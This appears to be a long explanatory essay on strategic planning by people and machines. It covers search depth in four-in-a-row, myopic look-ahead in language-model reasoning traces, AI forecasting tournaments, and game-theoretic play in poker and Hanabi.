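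The fitted programs predicted 41% of the moves held back from the fitting, a good result when a player may have twenty or thirty empty squares to choose from. Their search trees also helped predict how long people took to move and which squares they looked at, which makes it more likely that people search in a similar way.

The inferred depth was between four and six plies. Thirty people played five sessions each, and their inferred depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session even though they were playing faster. A sample of 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones showed the same trend.

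Deeper planning accounted for only part of people's improvement. Their ratings rose by about 90 points over the five sessions, enough for a player to go from scoring 50% against an opponent to scoring about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. With more time they planned deeper but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

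The estimate of four to six plies is probably too high. It exceeds what players report and what some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop. When the researchers made the program stop early too, the estimated depth fell, though it still grew with expertise. The program's plans also get vaguer with each ply, so a six-ply search doesn't work out all six moves clearly.

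People facing a game for the first time seem to do something much simpler. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed 121 board games based on noughts and crosses. They varied the board size, the number of pieces in a winning line, or the number of moves a player gets on the first turn. In some games, completing a line loses. They had 302 people play a selection of these games against each other, once each, and compared the 9,892 moves with three models. One chose moves at random. Another searched about five plies deep with a refined evaluation function. The third, the Intuitive Gamer, searched just one ply ahead. It scored each possible move by how far it advanced the player's own line and blocked the opponent's, and usually chose one of the highest-scoring moves.

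The one-ply model predicted people's moves best. On a typical move, it gave the person's actual choice about 1.7 times as much probability as the five-ply model did, and about twice as much as random choice did. It fit 243 of the 302 players clearly better than the other models did. It did worse on games in which completing a line loses, and its advantage shrank towards the end of a game, when fewer moves were left to consider and looking deeper became easier.

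A one-ply player of this kind can still respond to the opponent's threats. If the opponent has three pieces in a row and needs four, a player following the rule "block lines" will pick the right square without imagining the losing reply. The heuristic replaces looking a second ply ahead, but it fails when the threat takes a form the rule doesn't cover.

People can also imagine a long way ahead while thinking very little about each step. Collins and colleagues asked another 238 people to judge who would win each game, and how likely a draw was, before anyone had played it. The model that best matched their judgements simulated about six complete games, choosing every move with the one-ply rule. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as any model could given the noise in the data. The five-ply model accounted for 65% and needed about 500 times as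 many evaluations of the board. Resource rationality would predict this approach from someone who has just read the rules and may never play again.

### What language models write down

Language models that reason before answering often write text that looks like a search, such as "if I play here, they must block there, and then I can…". In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such text to measure how far ahead models look. They chose van Opheusden's four-in-a-row partly because they could compare the results with people's, and partly because models are unlikely to have memorised much about it.

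Twenty-seven models played in a tournament in which every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the rest of the analysis covers the 14 models whose full traces were available. These included DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and GPT-OSS-120B, which was entered twice at different levels of effort. Another language model, GPT-5, converted each of the 9,696 traces into a tree of the moves mentioned in it. On 140 traces that a person had also mapped by hand, GPT-5 got the tree's maximum depth right 98.6% of the time.

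The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 ply for one model to 3.48 for another, with a mean of 1.78. In the 140 traces mapped by hand, the typical trace contained between five and six candidate moves but little more than one opposing reply in total, so most candidates had no reply.

Language models with bigger search trees won more often. When Chen and colleagues separated the number of candidate moves from the depth of search, only the number of candidates had a detectable relationship with a model's win rate. Hamara's chess engine, in contrast, gained a lot from depth and little from a fourth or fifth candidate. This may be because the engine's trained network reliably puts a good move in its top three, while a language model that considers only three moves may miss the important one. But Chen and colleagues had only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to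 rise together, so their analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

### Do the models use what they find?

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the deeper parts of a trace affect the move. They scored board positions with a formula like van Opheusden's and tried four rules for deriving a model's choice from its own tree. The four rules work like this on the small tree from earlier.

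| Rule | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree: back up values by minimax | −4 | 2 | *b* |
| Myopic: score the position right after each candidate | 5 | 3 | *a* |
| Discount: give the deeper values a weight γ between 0 and 1 | 5 − 9γ | 3 − γ | *b* if γ is above 0.25 |
| No tree: ignore the trace and score every legal move | 5 | 3 | *a*, unless a move missing from the trace scores higher |

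Each rule turns its values into probabilities, so a higher-valued move is more likely but not certain. Chen and colleagues fitted all four rules to the moves each model made. They dropped one model that produced too few usable trees, which left 13.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. When only one of the two was correct, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for all 13 models. The no-tree rule also did worse than the myopic rule, so the traces carry information about the choice, but mostly in which moves the model considered, especially for models that considered only a few.

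For people, van Opheusden's group had found the opposite, with the full search predicting moves better than a myopic rule.

This result depends on the formula that scores the positions. If the formula misjudges positions deep in the tree, backing up its scores will make the predictions worse even if the model did use its look-ahead. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general formula, with fewer assumptions about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models. γ was still zero for ten of them, but it was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call these values small, but a weight of 0.44 would be enough to change the choice from *a* to *b* in the small tree. A fairer summary is that most of the models were myopic and one or two may have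 made some use of deeper moves.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether look-ahead shapes the choice. If it does, deleting it from the trace should change the move. For three of the models, they cut paragraphs out of the trace, gave the shortened trace back to the model, and made it answer immediately. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, which alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table gives the range across the three models when they removed more.

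| What else they removed | Move changed, cutting the chosen move's analysis | Move changed, cutting the longest analysis of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole analysis of that move | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's own first moves | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

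Removing everything about the chosen move from the trace often produced a different move, so the trace affects the choice. Putting back the shallowest paragraphs was almost enough to restore the original move, and adding the paragraphs about replies made hardly any further difference.

Deep look-ahead could still have influenced the choices in this experiment. A model may work through several replies and then write "so the centre square is strongest". That sentence mentions only the model's own move, so it would count as shallow and go back into the trace, where the model could repeat the conclusion without the analysis behind it. The pruning therefore shows that a model can choose without rereading its look-ahead, but the look-ahead may still have helped produce the conclusion. The fitted rules are better evidence on that point, because the full-tree rule should have predicted more moves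 if the conclusions came from deep analysis.

A "myopic" model can still block a line of three, because the scoring formula includes the opponent's threats. The models that gave these threats more weight relative to their own won more games. The models play rather like the first-time players that Collins and colleagues studied, who also judged each move by what it built and what it blocked. Unlike the models, though, those people probably did not imagine long sequences of replies and then disregard them.

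Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for why the models write out distant moves and then ignore them. The networks may be bad at carrying values back up a tree when the relevant sentences are far apart in a long text. They may have learned to react to obvious threats instead of comparing final positions. Or ignoring distant moves may be sensible, because if a model loses track of the board after three plies, its analysis of the fourth is unlikely to be reliable. The thinness of the trees supports this last explanation, since minimax is only as good as the list of replies it works from, and a trace with only one reply may have missed the best one. Chen and colleagues add that useless thinking takes people time and effort, whereas there may be nothing to discourage a model from writing analysis that it then ignores.

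### Are people really deeper?

Chen and colleagues conclude that human expertise rests on deeper search, while language models fail to act on their search. The claim about language models has good support for the models they tested, but only in one game. Their claim about people is too strong, because in van Opheusden's experiment, fewer oversights contributed slightly more to people's improvement than deeper planning did.

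It is also unsafe to compare 1.78 plies directly with four to six. The models' figure counts moves they wrote down, while the human figure comes from a program fitted to people's choices, which probably overstates how far they looked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods differ. A fairer comparison would fit the same program to the moves of both, without using the traces, or count the moves people mention when asked to think aloud.

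The written trace may also miss look-ahead that happens inside a language model's network, as it does inside Leela's. Some evidence comes from writing, where a model can choose a later word before it produces the words leading up to it. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found that its network already represented "rabbit" before it began the line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned that finding into a general test. A model counts as planning a later word if its network already represents the word, and if suppressing that representation changes the next word, changes something in between, and stops the later word from appearing.

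Google's Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, failed the test on the same rhyme. It wrote a good line ending in "habit", but chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. On programming tasks it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word to the next. Language models can look ahead internally, but not all of them do so on the same task. Planning the end of one's own sentence is also easier than planning against an opponent, because the opponent chooses half of the moves.

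### Does the result hold for newer models?

The models in Chen's tournament date mostly from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. The most capable models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, played in the games, but the analysis of traces did not cover them. The study therefore doesn't show whether the strongest models were myopic even then.

Results from chess don't easily fill the gap, because language models have been trained on enormous numbers of games and a strong move may come from memory. *Trapped in the Past?* (2026), by Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker, uses chess to separate what a model has stored from what it can work out. In general, such a test needs positions that are equally hard but differ in how familiar they are. A model that relies on memory should play much worse in the unfamiliar positions, while one that searches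 should play almost as well.

Most chess research does not try to measure planning. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, covering people, engines and language models. The studies concentrated on how players assess positions and choose moves, and far fewer examined explicit planning. Ciancarini and Pareschi did not count a good move as evidence of look-ahead unless a study had tested for it. By that standard, a rising chess rating shows that a model plays better, but not how it does so.

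ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes memorized knowledge much less useful. Its interactive games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A high score would not show that a model looks many moves ahead, because a system can do well by exploring efficiently and remembering what it has learned. Mastering a game's rules is also different from anticipating an opponent, and even more so from predicting how a real venture will turn out.

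Researchers could measure how far ahead closed models look without seeing their traces. They would need positions in which the best move changes with the depth of search, as it does between *a* and *b*. In one set, a move would look best at one ply but lose at two. In another, a move would look best at three plies but lose at four, and so on. The depth at which a model starts choosing the losing moves would show how much look-ahead affects its choices. People could play the same positions, so that people and models could be compared on the same scale.

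## Can machines predict how real ventures and events will turn out?

A chess program has a complete list of legal moves and a fixed rule for who has won, but a firm deciding whether to launch a product can't list everything its rivals might do or know in advance what each outcome will earn. Look-ahead can't supply these payoffs, because it only combines the numbers already assigned to the ends of the branches. If firm A's payoff from an unanswered price cut is recorded as 60 but would really be 35, searching deeper won't reveal the mistake.

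Firms therefore also need to predict outcomes. A forecaster weighs the available clues, such as the founders' experience or the size of the market, and estimates how well the venture will do. This resembles guessing which of two cities is larger, a task where take-the-best did well with very few clues.

### A tournament with no known answers

It is hard to test a language model's predictions because its training data may include the outcomes. Researchers can instead compare its judgements with those of experts. In 2024, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim found a correlation of 0.52 between a model's ratings of startup pitches and those of venture capitalists, though the model and the investors could have been making the same mistakes.

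In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used ventures whose results did not exist yet. The task was to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund new products before they are made. Every project had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, when nearly all the campaigns were still open, and archived them publicly before the results were known.

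OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project. It left out the product's name, the website and the money raised so far to make the project hard to look up. Nineteen language models then compared every project with every other in both orders, so each model made 870 comparisons. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won.

The human evaluators were 346 managers and three investors. The managers were American adults who worked full-time and said they had experience evaluating business alternatives. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. They ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

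| Evaluator | Rank correlation with results | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | below 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows the money raised by the five projects an evaluator ranked highest, divided by the money raised by the five most successful projects.

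### What a rank correlation of 0.74 means

A rank correlation is 1 when a predicted order matches the real one exactly, around 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a forecaster ranks eight projects like this:

| Actual rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rank | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Difference squared | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

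The squared differences add up to 22. With *n* projects, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 132/504 ≈ 0.74.

This forecaster put the best three projects in the top three places but in the wrong order, and swapped the two pairs at the bottom. It ordered 22 of the 28 possible pairs correctly, or 79%, the same share as Gemini. Squaring the differences makes one large mistake count more than several small ones.

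### How convincing is the models' win?

Gemini was the best of 19 models, so its lead may partly reflect luck. The average model is a fairer comparison, and it scored about 0.51, still slightly above the best of the three investors. The gap between Gemini and that investor was large, but with only 30 projects it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Gemini's lead over the managers was much clearer (*p* = 0.001).

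The models also had a better procedure than the people. Csaszar and colleagues had the models compare projects in pairs because ranking many at once is prone to error, but the investors had to rank many at once. Each manager saw only six projects, so their combined ranking is built from one-off judgements by hundreds of people. Everyone worked from text, which suits a language model, while real backers also see pictures and videos.

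Two projects, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, together raised 78% of the top five's total, so an evaluator who missed either one could not score above about two thirds in the money column. This is how the managers could do well on money despite a poor overall ranking.

Csaszar and colleagues did not compare the models with a simple rule, but one can be tested on their list of projects. Thirteen projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The rule "physical products raise more than software" applies to 221 of the 435 possible pairs and orders 192 of them correctly. Ranking all the physical products above all the software, with ties within each group, gives a rank correlation of about 0.63, higher than every human evaluator and the average model achieved. It's easy to pick a good rule once the results are known, and this one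 might do worse on other projects. Still, much of the models' advantage could have come from general information about what sells on Kickstarter.

Csaszar and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of reasoning. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, tended to predict better, while scores on a test of general knowledge showed no such link. But 19 models, many of them closely related, are too few to establish this, and some results count against it. DeepSeek's ordinary model had a higher rank correlation than its reasoning model, and the smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest.

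Critics such as the strategy scholars Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argue that real strategic foresight means forming a new theory about what could succeed, which past data can't provide. The tournament doesn't test this, as Csaszar and colleagues accept, because its entrants judged other people's ideas.

### Would a team have done better?

Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining all the models, all the people, or everyone also did worse than Gemini alone. Only pairing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, and that gain could easily be luck. Csaszar calls the loss from including a human an "augmentation trap". *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

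That is too general, because the researchers averaged rankings made separately, so no investor could question a model's analysis or add something it had missed. They also knew which model was best only after the campaigns had closed. A firm choosing in advance might have picked one of Anthropic's Claude models, which finished near the bottom among the models. Past results would have helped somewhat, since the order of the models in a second tournament, with 26 new projects and no human evaluators, had a correlation of 0.54 with their order in the first.

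In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) showed two Kickstarter videos to 348 people with experience of business strategy decisions. One video was for a water-filter bottle that succeeded and the other was for a charging device that failed. Participants listed each startup's pros and cons and then chose the one they expected to do better. Some could ask GPT-4o questions as they worked, and some had only three minutes per startup.

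| Share who chose the successful startup | Without GPT-4o | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per startup | 54% | 65% |

GPT-4o changed how people thought about the startups. Without a time limit, each participant's lists covered an average of 4.1 categories, such as costs or market size, when they worked alone and 9.4 when they used the model. A time limit reduced these averages to 3.2 and 4.2. People using the model also felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of their lists. But none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

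A small benefit is still possible. Under time pressure, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the model, a difference that would matter to an investor but could easily fall short of statistical significance in a sample of this size. The experiment also used only one pair of startups, so participants could have chosen correctly just because they liked water bottles. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to give weighted pros and cons based only on the videos. It could suggest how much each clue mattered, but people set the weights on their own lists and made the final choice. The tournament models picked the winners themselves, so the two results don't conflict.

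### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events, from elections to oil prices, and attract stronger human competition. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one of the best known, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

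Entrants predicted the answers to questions such as whether an American state would restrict data centres, and earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. This scoring rewards people and bots who answer many questions early and keep their answers up to date, but it also makes some rankings look better than they are. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, but also 33rd out of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Liang's first place doesn't have this problem, although the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

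Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it a 72% chance and the Pros 80%, the bots score −10.5. A score of zero means the two did equally well.

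| Season | Bots' average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027, and the bots had almost closed the gap by that summer.

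Results from another benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. Wilson's comparison is more reliable because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

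Teamwork also looks better in these tournaments than it did in Csaszar's. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, according to Metaculus. That difference could be due to luck. But adding weak bots clearly hurt. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

The bots' strength comes partly from how quickly they can do research. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He argues that people use judgement where proper analysis would take too long, and that AI doesn't need such shortcuts. Resource rationality would also predict less reliance on shortcuts when thinking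 takes less time and effort. But the bots still use some shortcuts. Metaculus's standard prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which is probably a good heuristic for questions that close within a few months.

### From predicting to strategising

The Kickstarter backers never saw the predictions, so a model's ranking could not affect how much a project raised. The forecasters also didn't have to act on their predictions. A strategist has to predict the results of her own actions, often while opponents are trying to predict what she will do.

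Predicting the effect of an action is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Today's systems may be better, but nobody has measured by how much.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can give bad advice. Suppose firms in some industry earn these amounts.

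| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| After a price cut | 30 | 70 |
| After holding | 20 | 60 |

A cut adds 10 to earnings whether demand is weak or strong. But suppose firms cut in eight out of ten weak years and only two out of ten strong ones. Earnings then average 38 when firms cut and 52 when they hold. A forecaster who has learned this pattern will correctly expect lower earnings in years when firms cut, but a manager who takes that forecast as advice will hold when she would earn more by cutting. She needs to know the effect of the cut itself, and a model's good record on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't show that it can estimate that effect.

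Opponents are also hard to predict because they can change their behaviour in response to the forecast. For example, firm A might hold its price whenever it thinks firm B will probably match a cut. If B earns more when A holds its price, B has a reason to appear likely to match. It can announce that it will defend its market share at any cost, or match a few small cuts early on. If B learns that A relies on a language model that reads B's public statements, it can write them to influence the model's forecast. Clues that predicted B's behaviour well when B was ignoring the forecaster may then become unreliable. The same could happen when forecasting an adversary's next move in a crisis.

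Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer some evidence from a setting where others do react. A forecaster makes money only by being more accurate than the market price, and other traders adjust that price as they learn. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch, the company whose bot came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. A few months' profit at one company could be luck, and successful traders are more likely to make the news. The events also seldom depend on the bets, so a trader can be right about the price of oil even if every rival knows her forecast. The fugitive at the river, by contrast, loses his advantage once his pursuer knows which bridge he has chosen.

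Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their tournament leaves out competitors' reactions. Its results are most relevant to firm A's estimate that a cut would earn 60 if B did not match it, because those earnings depend on thousands of customers who will never hear about the forecast. The results are much less relevant to the chance that B will match the cut, because B can gain by making A's forecast wrong.

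## When can a machine choose well without modelling the other player?

A player whose opponent gains by misleading her can protect herself by choosing without predicting what he will do. In some games she gives up very little by doing this. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without modelling his thinking, and Lee had no opposing mind to read. In *Will machines make strategy?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Kenneth Payne recalls that Lee glanced across the board and saw only the person moving the program's pieces.

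### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Suppose she plays her strategies with probabilities *x*, he plays his with probabilities *y*, and the table *A* lists her payoffs. Her average payoff is then *x*<sup>T</sup>*Ay*, and the minimax theorem states that

max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *x*<sup>T</sup>*Ay* = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *x*<sup>T</sup>*Ay* = *v*.

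The left expression is the most she can guarantee herself if he knows her probabilities and replies as well as possible. The middle expression is the least he can hold her to if she knows his probabilities. Game theorists call *v* the value of the game.

The probabilities are essential. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win earn 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who must choose one move and reveal it will lose, so without probabilities the left side would be −1 and the middle 1. If she plays each move a third of the time, she wins, loses and ties equally often whatever he does. The left side and the middle are then both 0, the value of the game. Even knowing her exact probabilities doesn't help him, provided he can't see her move before choosing his own.

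In these games, a strategy that secures *v* is also an equilibrium strategy. It works against any opponent because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's best reply is also the worst one for the player. A player who has prepared for the worst reply has therefore prepared for a perfectly rational opponent, and no other opponent can do more harm. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on game-playing programs, calls this "perfect defence".

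A player who chose each move by rolling a die would have finished level, on average, against the program that beat the language models by 6.4 wins in Zheng's experiment.

### What safety costs

Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, while playing each move a third of the time still earns 0. But a player who always plays paper loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors. If *q* is the chance that the opponent keeps favouring rock, and otherwise the opponent always plays scissors, paper earns an average of 0.25*q* − (1 − *q*) a round. This is above 0 only when *q* is above 0.8, so a player should be more than 80% sure that the opponent will keep favouring rock before committing to paper.

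Rock-paper-scissors makes equilibrium play look worse than it usually is, because every reply to the equal mixture does equally well on average. In poker, an opponent can make mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, that lose him money even against a player who ignores his habits.

The computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm relied on this when they built Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the number of decision points in that game at 10<sup>161</sup>, far too many to solve directly. Libratus first solved a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical.

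The program learned by playing against itself and keeping a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the one it chose. If such a program starts by playing rock against paper, it scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so it adds 1 to the regret for paper and 2 to the regret for scissors. It then plays moves in proportion to their regrets, so it plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Its latest strategy may keep fluctuating, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average of all its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

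During a match, Libratus computed a finer strategy for the later part of each hand. Each night it also computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents often used but its simplified version of the game left out. It used this information about its opponents to repair its own strategy, and the repairs worked against everybody. It made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because doing so would have made it exploitable too.

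In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is a bet one player must make before seeing any cards. Luck is very unlikely to explain this result over so many hands.

### Exploiting an opponent within limits

A player doesn't have to choose between complete safety and complete exploitation. She can accept a limited loss in the worst case in return for a gain if she is right about her opponent. Against the opponent who favours rock, some of her options are:

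| Chances of rock, paper, scissors | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1/9, 7/9, 1/9 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock otherwise captures two thirds of the possible gain, with a third of the worst-case loss of always playing paper. A player could earn the same by playing paper in two rounds out of three and the equal mixture in the rest, which means playing rock 1/9 of the time, paper 7/9 and scissors 1/9, but her worst-case loss would be twice as large. How she combines caution with exploitation therefore matters as much as how far she trusts her forecast.

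In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling limited how much a player could lose if her model of the opponent was wrong. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a later method, the restricted Nash response, which solves an altered game where the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely. The resulting strategy ranges from the equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 to the best response to the model when *p* is 1.

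The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) checks how much a new strategy could lose before playing it. Once the program has statistical evidence that the opponent departs from equilibrium, it builds a model from the smallest departures that fit the evidence. It then computes a restricted response and how much the most damaging possible opponent could win against that response. It plays the response only if that amount is within a set limit. A wrong model can therefore make the program miss a chance to exploit the opponent, but it can't push the average loss past the limit.

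They tested this on Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against one flawed opponent, setting *p* to 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure of a full best response. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing the best response with equilibrium play did much worse, exceeding the limit by a factor of about 14.

This is practical only in small games, because the program has to calculate the worst case exactly. In the largest game that Li and Huang tried, short matches also often gave the program too little evidence to act on. Hidden cards make it harder to learn about opponents. A poker player who folds usually keeps her cards secret, so nobody can count how often she bluffs. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) found that existing methods could misjudge even an opponent whose strategy never changed.

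### Six players and no guarantee

In 2019 a second program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to explain why the minimax theorem does not cover six-player poker. Each player in the game picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each calculate a different equilibrium and take their own place in it, two of them may end up side by side.

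In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. With three or more players, this may not hold, and two players can help each other at a third's expense, so a player can lose even while following an equilibrium strategy. Pluribus's training method also may not find an equilibrium in such a game.

Pluribus also reasons about opponents in general without modelling any particular player. Ordinary look-ahead fails when players hide information. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that assumes its opponent will play each move a third of the time will value all its own moves at 0, and so may always play rock. Pluribus instead lets every player in its search choose among four ways of finishing the hand: its basic strategy and three variants that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced plan then scores badly,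 because another player can switch to a strategy that exploits it. Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets reveal little about its cards.

Playing against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so it was probably the stronger player, though the margin is uncertain. Its results held fairly steady over 12 days of play against opponents who could track each player's habits, but the professionals might have found a weakness with more time. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs that had at first beaten top players at StarCraft 2 and Dota 2.

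Poker probably suits this approach because its players have little to gain from cooperating. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that an exact equilibrium strategy also did well in a tiny three-player version of poker, though again nothing guaranteed that it would.

These successes depend on computing a strategy in advance, which a language model doesn't do when someone just asks it to play. *SpinGPT* (2025) reported that the leading language models of the time could not play poker competently from a prompt, and attributed this to the shortage of good poker records in their training text.

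### Partners who follow conventions

Cooperation creates a different problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Neither can calculate which side the other will choose, so they need to know the local custom.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has become the standard test of this problem. Players try to build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own and relies on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Programs that train by playing with copies of themselves develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card". A new partner who doesn't know the code will take the hint as information about blue cards.

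The codes can differ even between programs built the same way. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that one leading program averaged 23.99 points when paired with itself but 20.99 with versions whose training differed only in its random starting point. Other-play shuffles the colours between partners during training, so that "blue" can't take on a private meaning. The resulting program did significantly better with people than the self-play program did.

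Learning from human games also works. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi programs built from human play scored higher with unfamiliar human partners than experts with over 500 hours of experience did. The experts had mostly played with people they knew, so they may have been good at the game but not at adjusting to strangers.

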